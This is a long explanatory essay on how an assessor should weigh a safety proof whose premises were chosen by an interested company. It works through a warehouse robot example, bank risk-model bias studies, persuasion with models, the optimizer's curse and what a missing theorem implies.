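Before adding up doubts, the assessor should find a set of limits that together still support the proof's conclusion. One such set is an approach speed of at most 1.5 m/s, braking of at least 1.6 m/s², a camera range of at least 1.8 m and a reaction time of at most 0.2 s. With these limits, the robot still has 5 cm to spare. It is easier to be sure that the brakes reach 1.6 m/s² than 2 m/s², so using up the margin this way reduces the doubt without changing the conclusion.

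### Strong assumptions and fragile conclusions

Econometricians, who use statistics to study economic questions, have long discussed trading a strong premise for a weaker one. The reason is that stronger assumptions make results less believable, a principle the economist Charles Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticizes researchers for reporting exact predictions that depend on assumptions they can't defend. One of the bad practices he lists is choosing assumptions to produce a predetermined conclusion, which he calls conflating science and advocacy.

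The law is a theorem when one assumption implies another. If nobody approaches faster than 0.5 m/s, then nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s, so it would be inconsistent to give the first claim a higher credence than the second. The law is less help when neither assumption implies the other, as with the assumptions that people walk slowly and that the brakes act instantly. The assessor has to judge those on the evidence.

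Manski recommends starting with the weakest assumptions and seeing what each stronger one adds. Leamer had earlier complained, in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), that econometricians often fit thousands of statistical models and report the one they like best. He wanted them to report which sets of assumptions lead to which conclusions. He considered a conclusion too fragile to believe if a minor change in the assumptions could reverse it.

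Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. In data from 44 American states in 1950, a simple analysis that included every variable suggested that each execution prevented thirteen murders. He then asked what researchers with different views would find in the same data if they could leave out the variables they considered doubtful. A "right winger", who thinks only the punishment variables clearly matter, could get anything from about 1 to 23 murders prevented per execution. A "bleeding heart", who thinks only the economic variables clearly matter, could get anything from 26 prevented to 12 *caused*.

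For the original robot, part of Leamer's map would look like this:

| Braking rate | Fastest approach the proof covers |
|---|---|
| 1.25 m/s² | 0 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.17 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.5 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 1.08 m/s |
| 3.85 m/s² | 1.5 m/s |

A company that published this whole table instead of only its middle row would tell customers that the robot needs nearly twice its current braking to be safe around people walking normally.

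*What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* replied to Leamer that his method is arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting, because somebody still has to decide which variables count as doubtful. Break-even values avoid part of this problem because nobody has to choose in advance how far to vary a quantity. But they exist only for quantities in the model, so the company's table would not cover forklifts.

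### Are the credences just guesses?

A skeptic could object that this arithmetic turns made-up numbers into other made-up numbers, because it is unclear where an assessor would get a figure like "1 in 1,000" for the chance that a premise is false. There is a lot of truth in this. Barrett and colleagues report that John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who developed the method Barrett's team used, advise caution about absolute figures and would use them mainly for less critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby have since proposed a method, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), that accounts for how far the claims depend on each other, but somebody still has to supply the starting numbers.

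However, an assessor who refuses to guess the chance of a false premise and accepts the one-in-a-billion figure unchanged has in effect set that chance to zero, which is the worst guess available.

The assessor can also leave out any number they have no basis for. Suppose they accept the 1 in 1,000 chance that a premise fails but don't know what the risk would be if one did. That risk could be anything from 0 to 1, so the total risk is between about one in a billion and about one in a thousand. Manski uses the same algebra for surveys. If a fifth of the people don't answer a yes-or-no question, and nothing is known about them, the share of "yes" in the whole population can only be narrowed to a range 20 percentage points wide. Such a range is often too wide to settle the question, but the assessor can see from it which missing number to look for.

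Another approach is to work backward from the decision. Ord and colleagues did this for the LHC, supposing for illustration that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of a flawed argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no grounds for that much confidence, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the last word. (The LHC has since run for years and the Earth is still here, though by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence than it seems.)

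Suppose the robot's assessor will accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious injury and thinks the risk is 1 in 100 if a premise fails. They can then tolerate up to 1% doubt about the premises. If they can't decide whether their doubt is 0.1% or 0.5%, they can approve the robot either way. If they can't decide between 0.1% and 10%, they need more evidence.

Some ways of guessing are also better than others. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 software systems that passed a given set of checks would ever fail because of a fault those checks should have caught. One can compare the answers with the records of systems already in use. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how to find the most pessimistic result consistent with the few things an assessor is willing to state, so the assessor doesn't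 have to invent the rest of a probability distribution.

Barrett and colleagues experimented with replacing human experts with language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which panelists give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. They value this approach because other people can repeat it. But a reproducible estimate may still be wrong, and an AI developer could try several models or prompts and report the panel whose estimates favor it most.

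Whatever the method, the assessor has to use their own credences, which should take into account that an interested prover chose the premises. Someone who learned only that "a survey of two hundred people found nobody approaching faster than 0.5 m/s" might reasonably be 95% sure of the company's premise. They should be much less sure once they know that the proof fails at 0.51 m/s.

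## Evidence that interested parties pick favorable models

An assessor who trusts a premise less because the prover chose it assumes that interested parties tend to choose in their own favor. Pfleiderer's chameleon models are examples, but a few examples can't show how common this is. Banking offers better evidence. Regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they need. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, and researchers can compare its estimates with those of other banks or with what happened later.

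### The same borrower, different estimates

In 2007, Germany introduced Basel II, an international agreement that gave banks a choice of two methods for calculating how much capital they need. Under the standard method, the capital needed for a company loan doesn't depend on the bank's opinion of the borrower. Under the model-based method, it rises with the bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose the model-based method. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, these banks estimated default probabilities for loans under both methods, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for the loans already moved to the model-based method.

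In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared different banks' estimates of the same firm's probability of default in the same year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined how much capital the bank needed. The terms of the loans can't explain the gap, because the estimates are of the firm's probability of default, which is the same whichever bank makes the estimate.

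The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated probability of default for loans under the model-based method was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. Among the quarter of these loans that the banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the default rate was 0.53%. Behn and colleagues calculate that with accurate estimates, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

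Most of the bias came from new loans. Loans that banks granted in the year after the reform had a larger bias than those from the year before, and the estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when those loans moved to the new method. This suggests that the bias didn't arise simply because banks moved the portfolios with the most optimistic models first.

A more innocent explanation is harder to exclude. If several banks assess a firm and the most optimistic one lends to it, the risk estimates on the loans actually made will be too low, even if no bank lowered its estimates on purpose. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point to interest rates, which averaged 8.8% on loans under the model-based method and 7.9% on the others. This suggests that the banks knew which loans were riskier, although the team could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the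 sample. The innocent explanation wouldn't do much to reassure an assessor anyway, since the banks would still have too little capital.

Supervisors had approved these models, but they examined them one at a time and didn't see the interest rates.

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) examined the default estimates that fifteen banks reported for large American loans they shared with other banks. They compared each estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it.

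Banks with less capital tended to give lower default estimates, which makes honest disagreement a less likely explanation for these differences. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point.

This design can't show whose estimates were right, because it compares banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults. Banks with little capital might also be less cautious. However, the pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times. It was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest those banks charged, as one would expect if the banks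 had left out relevant information. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same conclusions.

The German and American studies disagree about which loans had the most bias. Behn and colleagues found the most for the safest borrowers, and explain that a small cut to a low risk estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that low capital mattered most for risky borrowers, and explain that a high estimate needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. The studies may disagree partly because bias can be measured in proportions or in percentage points. But the incentive to save capital can explain either pattern, so neither pattern supports it much. The link between low capital and more bias is better evidence, because both teams found it and the incentive would not predict the opposite.

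### Trading losses that should have been rare

Banks also estimate their trading risk. A bank's 99% value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 days per quarter. A bank that takes more risk should report a larger figure, but its losses should exceed that figure no more often than before. If losses exceed it more often, the figure was too low.

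Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these excess losses at 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013 and found an average of 0.54 per quarter, close to what it should be. But when a bank's ratio of shareholders' money to assets was one standard deviation lower, the bank had 1.17 more excess losses the next quarter.

The obvious rival explanation is the financial crisis. The average rose from 0.09 per quarter in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009. A bank unprepared for the crisis could have lost capital just as its model was failing, even if it had reported its risk honestly. Begley and colleagues controlled for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, but this doesn't account for differences in how well prepared the banks were.

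Begley and colleagues looked at a regulatory threshold of five excess losses in a year, at which banks face closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank that has just crossed the threshold already faces much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from another excess loss. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it. The researchers think it unlikely that the quality of banks' models changes sharply at the threshold.

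The test is clever, but a bank with five recent failures may well have a somewhat worse model than one with four, and most of the excess losses came from a single crisis. The loan studies are more convincing because they compare estimates for the same borrower. Begley and colleagues also found that when banks had less capital, their reported risk responded less to recent market swings. These banks may have lowered their figures by using their freedom to choose the volatility they assumed.

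### How a wrong model can beat the truth

The banks knew things their supervisors didn't, but an interested party can also mislead an audience that has all the same data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who can't change or hide data and can only propose a model for interpreting them. The audience adopts the proposed model if it makes the known data at least as likely as the audience's own model does.

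In their example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor thinks that the same unknown chance of success, θ, applied to all five, and starts out considering every value of θ equally likely. The probability of this exact record is then

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%,

and the investor gives the next startup a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur replies that everything changed after the second failure, so the last three startups had a new chance of success, unrelated to the old one. On this model, the probability of the record is

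∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 8.3%.

This is five times higher, so the investor adopts the entrepreneur's model and now gives the next startup an 80% chance, even if the original model was true.

The investor has overlooked that the entrepreneur chose where to put the break after seeing the record. The break could go in any of four places. If the investor considers all four equally likely, the average probability of the record is about 3.8%, and the new model's advantage shrinks from a factor of 5 to about 2.3.

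### The trade-off between fit and movement

A persuader can't make the receiver believe just anything, because a model that changes the receiver's mind a lot can't also fit the data very well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with Pat, who thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain investment fund is good and will invest if that rises to at least 50%. The fund had high returns last year. A broker who wants Pat to invest could propose several models:

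| Model | Chance of high returns if the fund is good | Chance if it is bad | Overall chance of high returns | Pat's new credence that the fund is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat's own | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| Only good funds have high returns | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Good funds always have high returns, and a few bad ones do too | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |
| Every fund was bound to have high returns | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

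The second model would suit the broker best, but Pat rejects it because it makes last year's returns less likely than Pat's own model does. The third model fits those returns exactly as well as Pat's own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the listener accepts the persuader's model in a tie, so Pat adopts it and invests.

The limit follows from Bayes's rule. If a model raises the credence that the fund is good from p to q, then

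q = p × (chance of the data if the fund is good) / (overall chance of the data).

The chance in the numerator is at most 1, so the overall chance of the data is at most p/q. Moving Pat from 20% to 50% therefore requires a model that gives high returns at most a 40% chance. If Pat's own model had given them a 60% chance, no model could have persuaded Pat to invest.

People are therefore easiest to mislead about data that their own model explains badly. Even a true model explains highly random records badly, because any particular sequence of results is unlikely. A longer record can even help the persuader, since it offers more places to claim a break.

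### Why a rival may not help

Adding a second persuader with the opposite interest may not bring out the truth. Suppose somebody who wants Pat not to invest proposes the last model in the table. It fits perfectly, so the broker can't propose one that fits better, and Pat's credence goes back to 20%. The rival can't push it any lower, because the broker could then propose the same model. If Pat's own model was right, last year's returns were real evidence that should have raised the credence to 43%, but the competition has made Pat ignore them.

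Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when the receiver is willing to consider any model and the persuaders want to move the receiver in opposite directions, the only stable result is the belief the receiver started with. They apply this to a trial in which the prosecution and the defense each explain the same evidence, and the jury reaches the verdict it would have reached without that evidence. Someone who wants the jury to believe the truth may do better with a false model that leads to the right conclusion, because the true model may not fit the evidence well enough to persuade the jury.

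The theorem doesn't cover evidence with only one interpretation. Two experts arguing over what the robot company's survey of walking speeds means may cancel each other out. But if one of them goes to the warehouse and times somebody walking at 1.5 m/s, the company's 0.5 m/s premise is false.

New data can also expose a model chosen to fit old data. The management book *Good to Great* picked eleven companies after fifteen years of exceptional stock returns and explained what had made them great. At the time, their returns were eight times as likely under a model in which the companies had improved as under one in which nothing had changed. Over nearly twenty more years, the companies did slightly worse than average. With those years included, the model in which they improved fits 25% worse than the one in which nothing changed.

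Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver never asks why the persuader proposed a particular model, whereas a more skeptical receiver would treat the proposal as evidence. They defend this assumption with studies in which people paid too little attention to persuaders' motives. They also consider a receiver who requires models from biased persuaders to fit the data better. This receiver responds less to data in general and can still accept misleading models.

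### An experiment with advisors and investors

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested these ideas by having people play advisors and investors. Both saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, but investors didn't know when, or how likely a successful year was under each executive. The advisor sent the investor an account that gave the year of the change and the chance of success in any year before and after it. The investor then estimated the chance of success under the current executive and earned more for being accurate.

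Some advisors also earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, others if it was high, and others if it was low. Investors didn't know which kind of advisor they had. In one version of the experiment, the advisor knew the true numbers. In another, the advisor knew no more than the investor, and the investor knew this.

Advisors shifted their claims about the current executive in the direction that paid them more, and adjusted the rest of the account to make those claims more believable. In one of the paper's illustrations, the executive actually changed after year 6, and the chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An advisor who wants a high estimate could instead put the change after year 3 and say the chance rose from 33% to 72%. The date and the earlier chance don't directly affect anyone's pay, but they make the 72% fit the company's record.

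In Barron and Fries's experiment, investors whose advisor wanted a high estimate gave higher estimates than those whose advisor wanted a low one, even when the advisor had no private information. Barron and Fries also varied how well accounts fit the data, and investors were more likely to believe the accounts that fit better.

In another version, investors saw both the true account and one written by an advisor, and had to choose which was closer to the truth. They chose the advisor's 49% of the time. With only ten years of data, a false account can easily fit better than the true one, so the investors weren't necessarily careless, and studying the same data harder wouldn't have helped them much.

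Barron and Fries tried three ways of protecting investors: telling them about the advisor's incentives, nudging them, and giving them private information. None of these moved the average investor closer to the truth. Advisors did make less biased claims and write accounts that fit the data better when they had to compete with an account that fit well. A poorly fitting rival account restrains an advisor much less, even if it is true.

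The failure of disclosure should worry anyone who expects a conflict-of-interest statement to solve the problem. In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up that discloses the advisor's incentives in every round. Another part records what investors believed before they got any advice, which should make it easier to see how much the advice changed their beliefs.

### From statistical models to the premises of a proof

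The bank studies are most relevant to premises that are measured quantities, such as a braking rate or the probability that a world model is wrong. Like the banks, the prover supplies a number that outsiders can't easily check and benefits if that number is favorable. A bias of similar size could matter a great deal. If the robot company overstated its braking rate by 25%, its proof would cover people walking at up to 0.8 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. But the percentages from Germany don't carry over exactly, because they depend on what the banks stood to gain and how closely supervisors watched them.

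The evidence has little bearing on premises that the prover can't adjust, such as Lean's three standard axioms. Cryptographic assumptions are somewhere in between, because a cryptographer can't adjust how hard a problem is but can choose which problem to rely on.

A single fast walker can refute the robot company's premise, but refuting a bank's estimate of a 1% chance of default takes more than one default. Behn and colleagues could detect the bias because they had data on hundreds of thousands of loans, including which ones defaulted. There may be no such record for rare events, such as two brakes failing together, so a biased premise about them could go unnoticed for years.

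Judging premises by how well they fit the data would be especially mistaken in a safety proof. Suppose the company times ten people, all walking slower than 0.5 m/s. A model in which every speed up to 0.5 m/s is equally likely makes these measurements 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as a model in which every speed up to 1.5 m/s is equally likely, so Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver would adopt the first model. But if the company timed only people pushing carts, the measurements don't show how fast people without carts walk. A cautious limit will usually fit a survey worse than a tight one, because it allows for people the survey missed.

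## What to infer from the prover's choice of assumptions

A defender of the robot company could object that the evidence about banks and advisors is irrelevant. They would say that a proof should be judged only by its steps and premises, and that trusting it less because the company profits from it is the fallacy of attacking the speaker instead of the argument.

The objection is correct about whether φ follows from Γ, since a proof checker gives the same answer whoever wrote the proof. But the assessor must also judge how likely Γ is to be true, and how likely φ would be to hold if Γ were false. The assessor usually has only partial evidence about either, and what that evidence shows depends on how it was selected.

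In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker had decided in advance to report on those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1, so the listener should be 89% sure that the coin favors heads. If the speaker always reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails. The odds are then 1 to 16, so the listener should be only 6% sure.

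As with the report of three heads, the assessor learns from the company's proof both that φ follows from Γ and that the company chose this theorem from all those it might have offered.

### Premises that look better than they are

Suppose the company could use any of ten premise sets to prove its robot safe. An assessor with unlimited time would end up 70% sure of each set. A real assessor has only a morning, so their credence in each set will be too high or too low, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The company has a good idea of which set will look best to the assessor, and builds its proof on that one.

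On average, the highest of ten such estimates is about 1.5 standard deviations above the middle, so the assessor will be about 85% sure of the premises. If the company had a hundred sets to choose from, the highest would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, and the assessor would be about 95% sure. The assessor should be only 70% sure in either case, so with a hundred sets they would put the chance that something in Γ is false at about 5% instead of 30%.

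This can happen even if nobody lies and the assessor is unbiased. The assessor's errors would average out to zero over all hundred sets, but the assessor sees only the one the company picked because it looked good.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that winning an auction is bad news about the prize, because it means the other bidders had lower estimates of its value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives some examples. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. When students bid on a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Bidders in groups of three or four made some profit, but those in groups of six or seven lost money.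 Similarly, the assessor does worse when the company has more premise sets to choose from.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that someone who picks the best-looking option may be making the right decision but expecting too much from it. An assessor who has to pick one of several proofs can reasonably pick the one with the most convincing premises, as long as they don't take their first impression of those premises as their credence.

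The effect persists even when one option is better than the rest. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) covers a choice among three options. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, picking the option that looks best finds the true best 73% of the time, but overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) For the robot's assessor, 0.54 standard deviations would be about 5 percentage points.

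### How much to take off

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average the estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, works through the formula. In terms of premises, let V be the credence the assessor reached by examining a set, and μ the average credence that sets of this kind deserve. The corrected credence is

αV + (1 − α)μ, where α = 1 / (1 + (e/s)²).

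Here e is the standard deviation of the assessor's errors, and s is the standard deviation of the credences the sets warrant. In the example above, every set warrants exactly 70%, so s and α are both 0, and the corrected credence is 70% however good the set looks. If the sets do differ, with s at 10 points, α is ½, and a set that looks 95% likely gets a corrected credence of 82.5%.

The formula works without the number of premise sets the company tried, which helps because the company probably won't reveal it. A longer search makes the company more likely to find a set that looks 95% likely. But if the errors on different sets are independent, such a set needs the same correction whether the company found it on the first try or the hundredth.

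The correction depends heavily on how hard a premise is to judge. Suppose μ is 70% and s is 10 points. The assessor can judge a premise about braking to within 5 points, so α is 0.8. A premise about how people react to robots is harder to judge, with errors of 20 points, so α is only 0.2. If the braking premise looks 85% likely and the one about people looks 95% likely, the corrected credences are 82% and 75%, so the braking premise is more likely to be true even though it looked less likely at first.

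titotal simulated this situation with charities. Half of the charities in the simulation were "speculative", meaning that estimates of how many lives they saved had errors four times as large as for the others, although they were no better or worse on average. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. After the correction, the choice between the best-looking charity of each type was right about 75% of the time. A company that simply looks for premises an assessor will accept will therefore tend to end up with premises that are hard to check, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

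### The trouble with the correction

The assessor has to estimate μ, s and e. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents the Bayesian correction as straightforward, but a commenter on it objects that the correction only replaces one set of estimates with another. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so when somebody has selected the results. titotal adds that nobody observes the true values directly, and that the formula overcorrects if the errors on different options are correlated. The formula also assumes bell-shaped distributions, which can't be quite right for credences, since they have a maximum of 100%.

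An assessor can still get rough figures. Records of how often similar premises turned out to be false would give an idea of μ. Two assessors could judge the same premises separately, and the typical gap between their judgments would show how large their errors are, though it would miss any error they share, such as one that could arise if both relied on the company's own survey. *Decision System Engineering* points out that when the biases differ between options, the winner is selected partly for its bias. So if the company's evidence is more flattering for some premises than for others, the assessor should correct for that separately.

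The assessor also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. GiveWell, which ranks charities, doesn't explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse, partly because of these difficulties. It already multiplies the estimated benefit of one deworming treatment by 0.13, because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal isn't fully convinced that GiveWell's approach is enough, but agrees that applying the correction on top of that factor would be a mistake. Likewise, an assessor who has already discounted the survey of walking speeds because the observers stood in the packing area shouldn't discount it again for the same reason.

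Making no correction can be much worse than making a rough one. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to find a better way of making some decision, such as setting prices. Of these, 53 used a model's predictions to estimate the improvement, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had picked the decision.

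Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using made-up data in which no method could achieve higher employment than random assignment. The usual approach still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are zero. One of the teams behind those estimates has since begun checking them by a better method, with promising early results.

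The papers gave several reasons to trust their figures, for example that the model predicted accurately or that the evaluation used a second model built from separate data. Bastani and colleagues show that large false gains are possible even when all of these are true, because both models can be wrong in the same way. Where the original assignment was random, the safer method is to measure outcomes only for people who happened to get the assignment the new policy would have given them. The robot's assessor can do something similar by timing people in the aisles where the robot will work.

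### Why silence can be bad news

The assessor can also use the company's choice to infer something about the theorems it didn't offer. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. The customer may well wonder why the salesman chose that comparison.

Milgrom's 1981 paper models such a sale as a simple game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each of them but can't misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can verify them. He earns more when the buyer purchases more. Milgrom proves that if the buyer takes the salesman's motives into account and can tell when he is holding something back, the salesman will disclose everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

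Suppose each robot maker knows, and can prove, the highest approach speed at which its robot is safe. That speed is 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 m/s, and each is equally common. If buyers assumed that a maker who publishes nothing has an average robot, safe up to 1.25 m/s, makers with robots safe up to 1.5 or 2 m/s would do better to publish. The remaining silent makers would then average 0.75 m/s, so those at 1 m/s would publish too. Only makers at 0.5 m/s would stay silent, and buyers would know it. Economists call this process unraveling.

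In Milgrom's general proof, no seller can end up underestimated, because an underestimated seller could reveal everything and get the right estimate. Since the buyers' estimates are also correct on average, no seller is overestimated either.

The same reasoning applies to vague claims. Milgrom notes that if a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. An assessor could correctly reason the same way about a robot provably safe among people approaching at "up to 0.5 m/s", because the company picked the highest speed for which the proof works.

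Milgrom writes that his argument is essentially one that Sanford Grossman had already given in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Milgrom and John Roberts took up the case of several interested parties in 1986. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* credits that work with starting the formal study of whether a decision maker gains from consulting more of them, and adds that one biased expert can sometimes be better than two.

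This argument assumes that the seller can't lie and that the buyer can detect withholding. Proofs fit the first condition unusually well, because a company can't get a proof checker to accept an invalid proof, apart from bugs in the checker. The second condition is much less realistic. An assessor usually can't tell whether the company knows of no stronger theorem because the robot is unsafe, because the mathematics is too hard, or because nobody tried. Companies with bad news then look the same as companies with no news, so the unraveling stops partway.

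People also tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what they learned. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seemed to understand this, because their beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

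The importance of feedback is worrying for safety proofs. Players of a game can learn quickly that silence usually means bad news, but an assessor who approves a robot might not learn this until an accident years later.

### Putting a number on a missing theorem

Unraveling implies that silence always means the worst. Bayes's rule gives a more moderate answer if the assessor isn't sure that the prover could have proved more.

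Suppose the company's proof for a new robot relies on an assumption A, that the lights are on whenever the robot moves. The assessor is 90% sure of A and fully trusts the other premises. The assessor doesn't know how well the camera works in the dark, and gives a 50% chance that the robot is safe even if A fails. Before considering what the company left out, the assessor's credence that the robot is safe is

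0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

But the company would have liked to advertise a robot that is safe in the dark. If it is safe in the dark, the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the company would have proved safety without A. Now imagine 100 such companies:

- 50 have robots that are safe in the dark. Of these, 40 publish a proof that doesn't need A, and 10 publish only the proof that assumes A.
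- 50 have robots that aren't safe in the dark. They can't prove safety without A from true premises, so all 50 publish only the proof that assumes A.

The assessor is looking at one of the 60 companies that published only the conditional proof. Only 10 of them have robots that are safe in the dark, so the assessor's credence that this company's robot is safe in the dark should drop from 50% to 17%. Their credence that it is safe overall falls from 95% to about 92%.

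In general, if p is the credence that the system is safe even without A, and d is the chance that the prover would then have proved it, the new credence is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Starting from p at 50%, the results are:

| Chance that the company would have proved it | Credence that the robot is safe without A | Overall credence if A is 90% likely | Overall credence if A is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
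| 0% | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 20% | 44% | 94% | 72% |
| 50% | 33% | 93% | 67% |
| 80% | 17% | 92% | 58% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% | 52% |

A prover's silence is therefore stronger evidence when the prover has the skill, money and motive to prove more. The last two columns show that silence also matters more when A is doubtful. Even the drop from 95% to 92% raises the assessor's doubt about safety from 5% to more than 8%.

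A valid proof of safety can make an assessor less confident that the system is safe. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that this warehouse will run the robot in the dark, so A is only 10% likely. Before seeing any proof, the assessor thought the robot had an 80% chance of being safe with the lights on and a 50% chance with them off, or 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53% overall. The proof raises the 80% to 100%, but the missing theorem lowers the 50% to 17%, so the total falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.17, or about 25%. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky describes a similar pattern in which a listener's credence rises as an advocate makes each point, then drops sharply when the advocate stops, because the listener now knows there are no more points to come.

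Missing evidence for A can matter more than a missing theorem. The company could have asked the warehouse manager whether the lights stay on. Suppose that if A is true, the company had an 80% chance of finding good evidence for it and showing the assessor, and that if A is false, no such evidence exists. If the company offers none, the assessor's credence in A falls from 90% to 64% by the same formula. Together with the missing theorem, this lowers the overall credence in safety to about 70%.

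The missing theorem will be stronger evidence as AI systems like CryptoProver make proofs easier to produce, because "we didn't have time to prove it without A" is becoming a weaker excuse. This also makes it easier for a company to try a hundred sets of premises and keep the one that looks best, so the premises it does offer deserve more suspicion.

### When the choice is uninformative

A missing theorem should count against the company only if the company would probably have proved it, had it been true. The company hasn't proved that its robot is safe during an earthquake, but nobody would have expected it to prove this even if it were true, so d is close to 0 and the omission is hardly evidence. A competitor who wanted to discredit the company could list many more omissions like this, because for any theorem somebody can think of a stronger one.

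Standard premises are uninformative for the same reason. Nearly everyone who uses Lean relies on its three standard axioms, whether or not they have something to hide. The prover's motives also matter little if someone else chose the premises, as when an assessor writes the trusted statement that the proof has to match. The prover may still have chosen which of several such statements to try to prove, and that choice matters more when the prover offers a whole series of theorems.

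Provers also make some assumptions only to keep the mathematics manageable. The robot proof assumes that people walk in straight lines. Dropping this assumption would complicate the algebra but make the robot no less safe, because someone in front of it who takes a curved path at the same speed needs longer to reach it. The proof also assumes that people approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, and the robot's safety does depend on this, because it can hit people who approach faster.

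An assessor can often tell which kind of assumption they have by searching for a case in which it fails and the system does harm. If they find one, the assumption does more than simplify the proof. If they find none after a serious search, the prover's claim that it was made just for convenience becomes more believable. That claim is also more believable if people with no stake in the result have made the same assumption in similar proofs.

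Once the assessor has checked a premise thoroughly, the fact that the prover chose it no longer matters. Someone who has watched the warehouse for a month and seen that the lights always stay on while the robot is moving learns nothing more about the lights from the company's motives. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. A person who already knows the subject well has no reason to suppose that an opponent's argument hides further facts, and so has only the facts in the argument to consider.

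When the assessor can't check a premise, it is often easiest to ask the company whether it tried to prove the result without that premise, and what went wrong. An engineer might reply that the camera can't see anyone in the dark, or that the team never measured its range in the dark. If the camera can't see in the dark, the assessor knows that the robot is unsafe without the premise. If nobody measured the range, the assessor can turn off the lights and measure it.

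## How a chosen series of true theorems can mislead

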